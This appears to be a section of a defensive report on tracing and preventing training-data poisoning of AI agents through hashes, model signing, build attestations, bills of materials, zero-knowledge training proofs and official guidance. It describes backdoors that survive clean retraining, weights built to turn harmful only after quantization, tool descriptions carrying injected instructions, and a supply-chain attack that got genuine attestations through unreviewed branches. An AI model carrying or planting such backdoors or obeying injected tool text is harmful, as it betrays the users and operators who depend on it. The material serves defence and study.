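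### Hashes, signatures, attestations and bills of materials

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single character gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same number. If the shop hashes each session as soon as the recording ends, it can detect any later edit. An intruder who could change both the session and its stored hash could hide the edit, so the shop needs to keep the hashes elsewhere or sign them.

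A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing all of them together. A single signature covers a list of every file's hash, so the check fails if any file changes. A successful check shows that whoever held the private key signed exactly these files.

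A dataset supplier can also let buyers check single sessions. The supplier hashes each session, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. Together, the hashes form a Merkle tree. To prove that a particular session was among the 4,000, the supplier needs to provide only that session and 12 hashes, because $2^{12} = 4{,}096$.

A build attestation is a signed statement of how a file was made. For ordinary software, it typically names the build system, the source code version and the build instructions. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for grading this evidence. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that at Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the file and authenticates the attestation. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing key. For a model, an attestation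 could give the hashes of the base model, the training sessions and the training program.

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were first designed to list software components. CycloneDX added machine learning models and datasets in version 1.5, in 2023, and SPDX added AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0, in 2024. Both now have fields for a model's training data, limitations and intended use. Most of these fields are optional, so a file can meet the standard and still contain very little about the training data.

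| Record | What a valid one shows | Poison it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash | Poison already in the file at that time |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key vouched for these files | Poison that the keyholder didn't notice, or that a thief signed with the key |
| Build attestation | A particular system made the file from particular inputs | Poison in those inputs, or malicious code inside the build |
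| Bill of materials | The publisher listed these ingredients | Poison in a listed ingredient, or in one the publisher left out |

### How much publishers record now

Model signing works today, but how many people use it is unclear. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Its download software also compares checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* treats this as separate from checking the signature, since a matching checksum shows that the download is intact but not who published it.

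In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, says Kaggle's upload software now signs models and Kaggle verifies the signatures. Version 1.0 of the signing tool came out in April 2025 and version 1.1 that October. As of July 2026, official support for signing datasets and agents' instruction files was still planned. The tool treats a model as a folder of files, so the shop could probably use it to sign a folder of sessions, though the signature would label them as a model.

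The best figures on bills of materials come from Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*. They studied the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. For each one, they used an OWASP tool to generate a bill of materials in the CycloneDX format from the model's public page. The files scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness. Every file had the basic fields that the format requires, but on average only about a fifth of the fields for documenting the model itself were filled in. The files named a training dataset for 38,542 models, or 39%.

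Because the researchers generated all the files, these numbers measure how well publishers document their models, not how many publishers issue bills of materials. The perfect score for required fields mostly shows that the tool can fill them in. Less popular models seem to have much worse documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, a 2026 audit covering models at nearly all levels of popularity, found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million Hugging Face models declared a training dataset and 29.6% named a base model. Even a declared dataset is a weak record if the publisher gives only its name, because the contents may have changed since training.

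Compression can also break the chain of records. Many people run small models from quantized files, which store the weights at lower precision and are often made by a third party. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) point out that the original publisher's signature doesn't cover the quantized file. The third party can sign the new file, but this only shows who made it. To show that the file is a faithful copy, someone else has to compress the original again and get exactly the same bytes.

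Liu and Tsai checked 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for compressed (quantized) models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly. The GGUF format has no field for the software environment that produced a file, so no repository could have fully met this standard. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published details alone. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each group of weights, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

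An exact match would rule out tampering during compression. Comparing the compressed weights with the originals could not easily do this, because compression changes nearly all of them. A match would not rule out a backdoor in the original model. An attacker can even design weights that behave normally at full precision and become harmful when somebody compresses them honestly, and the compressed file would still match exactly.

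### Finding the sessions that a tampered tool affected

Suppose the shop recorded its 4,000 sessions in 20 batches of 200 and stored with each session its source, the exact version of the teacher model, an identifier for a snapshot of the environment, and a hash of the session. Each snapshot contains hashes of every tool's code and description. In August, the company that makes the shop's parcel-tracking tool announces that an attacker altered one release, and publishes that release's hash.

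The shop searches its snapshots for the hash and finds it in batches 9 and 10, which contain 400 sessions. The teacher called the tool in only 260 of them, but the shop should remove all 400, because the teacher reads a tool's description whether or not it calls the tool, and the description could have contained an injected instruction. The shop then checks the other 3,600 sessions against their stored hashes to make sure nobody has changed them.

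The shop also needs to know what it has made from the 400 sessions. It can treat its records as a graph, with an arrow from each input to everything made from it. If $x$ is the altered tool, the suspect items are

$$D(x) = \{\, v : \text{a path of arrows leads from } x \text{ to } v \,\}.$$

This set includes the 400 sessions and the agent that the shop trained on them. If the shop later used 1,000 of that agent's conversations to train a second version, those conversations and the second version are suspect too. If the shop doesn't record which model version produced each conversation, it might clean the original dataset and then reintroduce the same bad behaviour by training on its logs.

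Next, the shop has to choose a starting point for retraining. One in ten of the original sessions is suspect, so if the shop shuffled them and trained on 16 at a time, the chance that the very first update used at least one suspect session is

$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\%.$$

After ten updates, it is practically certain. Every checkpoint that the shop saved during the run is suspect, so the shop should check the hash of the downloaded base model and start again from it. Training the existing agent further on the 3,600 good sessions would be riskier, because clean training left some backdoors almost intact in the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues. Starting again also takes little compute with a small model.

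The records identify every session involving the altered release, so the shop doesn't have to work out which of the 400 sessions are poisoned. This is a big advantage over the guard models, which missed most of the poisoned service desk sessions. The shop loses some good sessions, but it can record them again. But the records are useful only after somebody discovers the tampering, because the shop has no hash to search for if the toolmaker never notices.

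Without snapshots, the shop could still search the sessions for calls to the tool. If the teacher called it at the same rate throughout, the search would return 2,600 sessions from all 20 batches, and the shop couldn't tell which release of the tool had answered each call. The search would also miss the 140 suspect sessions in which the teacher saw the tool's description but never called it. The shop could discard all 4,000 sessions and pay to record new ones, or keep some and risk including poisoned ones. It would also have to replace the base model if it no longer had a trustworthy copy.

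Outside tools and suppliers make good records harder to keep. If the toolmaker runs the tool on its own servers, the shop can't hash the code, and the toolmaker could change the tool's behaviour without changing its version number. The shop would have to save each reply with the time it arrived, then rely on the toolmaker to say when the tampering began. For sessions it bought, the shop depends on the seller's records. The seller could invent these, though a signature would make it hard for the seller to deny having supplied them.

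OpenSSF wants to let developers automate this kind of search. Maruseac describes feeding signed records into GUAC, an open-source program that maps how software components depend on one another. A developer could then mark a dataset as unusable and get a list of the models that need retraining. He presents this as an ideal that may be a few years away.

### What a valid record leaves open

A signature doesn't show that content is harmless. If an honest supplier signs a dataset that contains forty poisoned sessions, the signature is still valid. The shop can use the signature to find out whom to contact, and other customers can use it to check whether they have the same files.

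There is often nobody to contact about web text, because many sites accept anonymous comments and an author's name on a page proves little about who wrote it. A company that crawls the web can hash its copy of each page and sign the hash along with the address and time. Anyone can then confirm what the crawler collected, but the company is not vouching for the content. Hashes would catch the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues described, but not a malicious comment that was already on the page when the crawler first arrived.

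An attacker can also take over an honest publisher's account. On June 1, 2026, malicious versions of Red Hat software packages appeared on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 90 malicious versions across 32 packages. They carried Miasma, a program that stole passwords and access keys and tried to spread to other packages. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a GitHub account compromised through a malicious code-editor extension. The company found no affected Red Hat products.

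These packages did carry valid SLSA attestations. Wiz's *Miasma* describes them as valid, and Microsoft calls the signatures authentic. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) gives the most detailed explanation. The attacker used the stolen account to create temporary branches, which are separate lines of a project's code, and added release instructions to them. This avoided the main branch, where changes need a review. npm checked that the request came from the right project and from a file with the right name, but apparently not which branch the file was on. The release then received a genuine attestation with accurate details, including the name of a branch that in one case had existed for about a second.

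Microsoft also describes the attestations on packages that the malware later infected as "forged". The malware had no right to request them, but it used stolen access to get them from the real signing service. The signatures themselves were therefore probably genuine, which would be consistent with "valid".

A valid attestation doesn't necessarily meet SLSA's higher standard either. After a related attack in May 2026, several reports said the malicious packages had Build Level 3 attestations. SLSA corrected this, because npm's built-in system reaches only Level 2. Level 3 would have blocked the May attack, in which one build planted files that a later build reused. It probably wouldn't have blocked the June attack, because the attacker wrote the release instructions and didn't need to interfere with another build. SLSA's Source Track, part of version 1.2, records whether a change went through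 branch protection and review, so a customer who required that evidence could have rejected the June packages.

Miasma is only an analogy for a poisoned model, because the packages contained ordinary malware that ran during installation. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that in the campaign's next wave, on June 5, attackers planted files in a Microsoft code repository that would run when a developer opened the repository in certain editors or coding agents. This wave didn't involve a package, so there was no package attestation to check.

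Still, somebody who stole a dataset supplier's account could publish poisoned sessions in much the same way, with a true statement that they came from that supplier. The shop can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which account, branch and training job a file should come from, and rejecting anything else. This rule would have caught the temporary branches in June, but not the packages published in May, which came from the expected account, project and branch. The only visible oddity in May was that the packages were published even though their release jobs had failed.

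### Proving which data trained a model

A supplier's attestation about its training is still the supplier's word. Cryptographers are trying to replace it with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone check a calculation without seeing the private data in it. The supplier first publishes a commitment to its dataset $D$ and its starting weights $\theta_0$. A commitment works like a hash, in that the supplier can't change the data afterwards without detection. The supplier then proves that each training step followed the agreed rule, for example

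$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t), \qquad B_t \subseteq D,$$

where $B_t$ is the batch of examples in step $t$, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the supplier slips in an example from outside $D$, the proof fails. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds a data policy to the proof, so a buyer could also require that no more than a certain share of the examples came from one source.

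Proving a training step is slow, but no longer absurdly slow for a small model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects published figures for fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. VeriLoRA needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* needs 17 to 31 seconds on two to four large graphics processors, though the size of the model isn't given. That system checks a finished proof in under a fifth of a second.

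Suppose the shop's adapter takes five passes through 4,000 sessions, with 16 sessions in each step. That makes 1,250 steps:

| System | One proof per 16 sessions | One proof per session |
|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | 42 to 86 hours | 28 to 58 days |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | 6 to 11 hours | 4 to 7 days |

These are rough estimates that depend heavily on how many sessions fit into one proof. Long sessions need more computing resources because the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Xia and colleagues report that one step for a seven-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on a single processor only because the prover handles one layer at a time. A supplier with many customers could afford a few days of computing, but probably not two months.

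Proving the full pretraining process of a language model is impractical. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call such proofs "prohibitively expensive" and instead prove the finished model's score on a test text, which is easier. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses the text, and the trainer proves the committed model's score on it. For 512 tokens, the main calculations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

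This stops a supplier from submitting one model for testing and selling another. But it doesn't prove which data the supplier used, and a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger. *ZKPROV*, a 2025 design, is closer to what the shop would want. An authority such as a hospital authenticates a dataset, and each of the model's answers comes with a proof that links it to that dataset.

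Trusted hardware is much faster. A protected area of a processor runs the training and signs a statement of what it ran. Erfan and colleagues mention one such system, AICert, which links the training settings, the hashes of the datasets and the finished model. The buyer has to trust the chip's maker and the software in the protected area. Alternatively, an outsider can repeat parts of the training from saved checkpoints. This also takes little computation, but it gives only statistical evidence. For a small supplier today, trusted hardware looks like the most practical of these methods.

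A perfect proof that the shop's agent trained on 4,000 particular sessions would rule out secret additions to the training set and guarantee that the dataset the shop inspects is the one the model trained on. It would not show that the data is clean, because the proof would still hold if forty of the sessions were poisoned.

### What official guidance and law ask for

Most official advice on poisoning is voluntary. The fullest advice on records is in *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. *AI Data Security* recommends verifying data with hashes, signing changes to it, and keeping a signed, unalterable log of where it came from. It also says that developers of foundation models should be able to give assurances about their data sources and certify that their training data contained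 nothing known to be compromised. Publishers who don't name their datasets would find it difficult to provide either.

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners is voluntary too. The agencies list data poisoning and compromised third-party components among the risks of agents, and warn that compromised components can be very hard to detect because agent systems are not very transparent. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. The shop's agent handles home addresses and issues refunds, so using it arguably goes against that advice.

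Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compiled a reference catalogue of attacks. It imposes no duties, but it suggests that providers of datasets downloaded from the web publish hashes and that users check them. Several image datasets already allow such checks.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act binds only providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pretrained components. The article doesn't prescribe hashes, signatures or any particular format. Article 10, which covers data governance for the same systems, comes closer to requiring records, because it obliges providers to address how they collected their data and where it came from.

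These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, delays them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts.

An ordinary customer service agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, although data protection law would still apply if it leaked customers' addresses. A company that used the same small model to rank job applicants would have to comply with Article 15. The shop would have to get its records by contract, for example by refusing to buy sessions that lack a source, a teacher version or a signed list of hashes.
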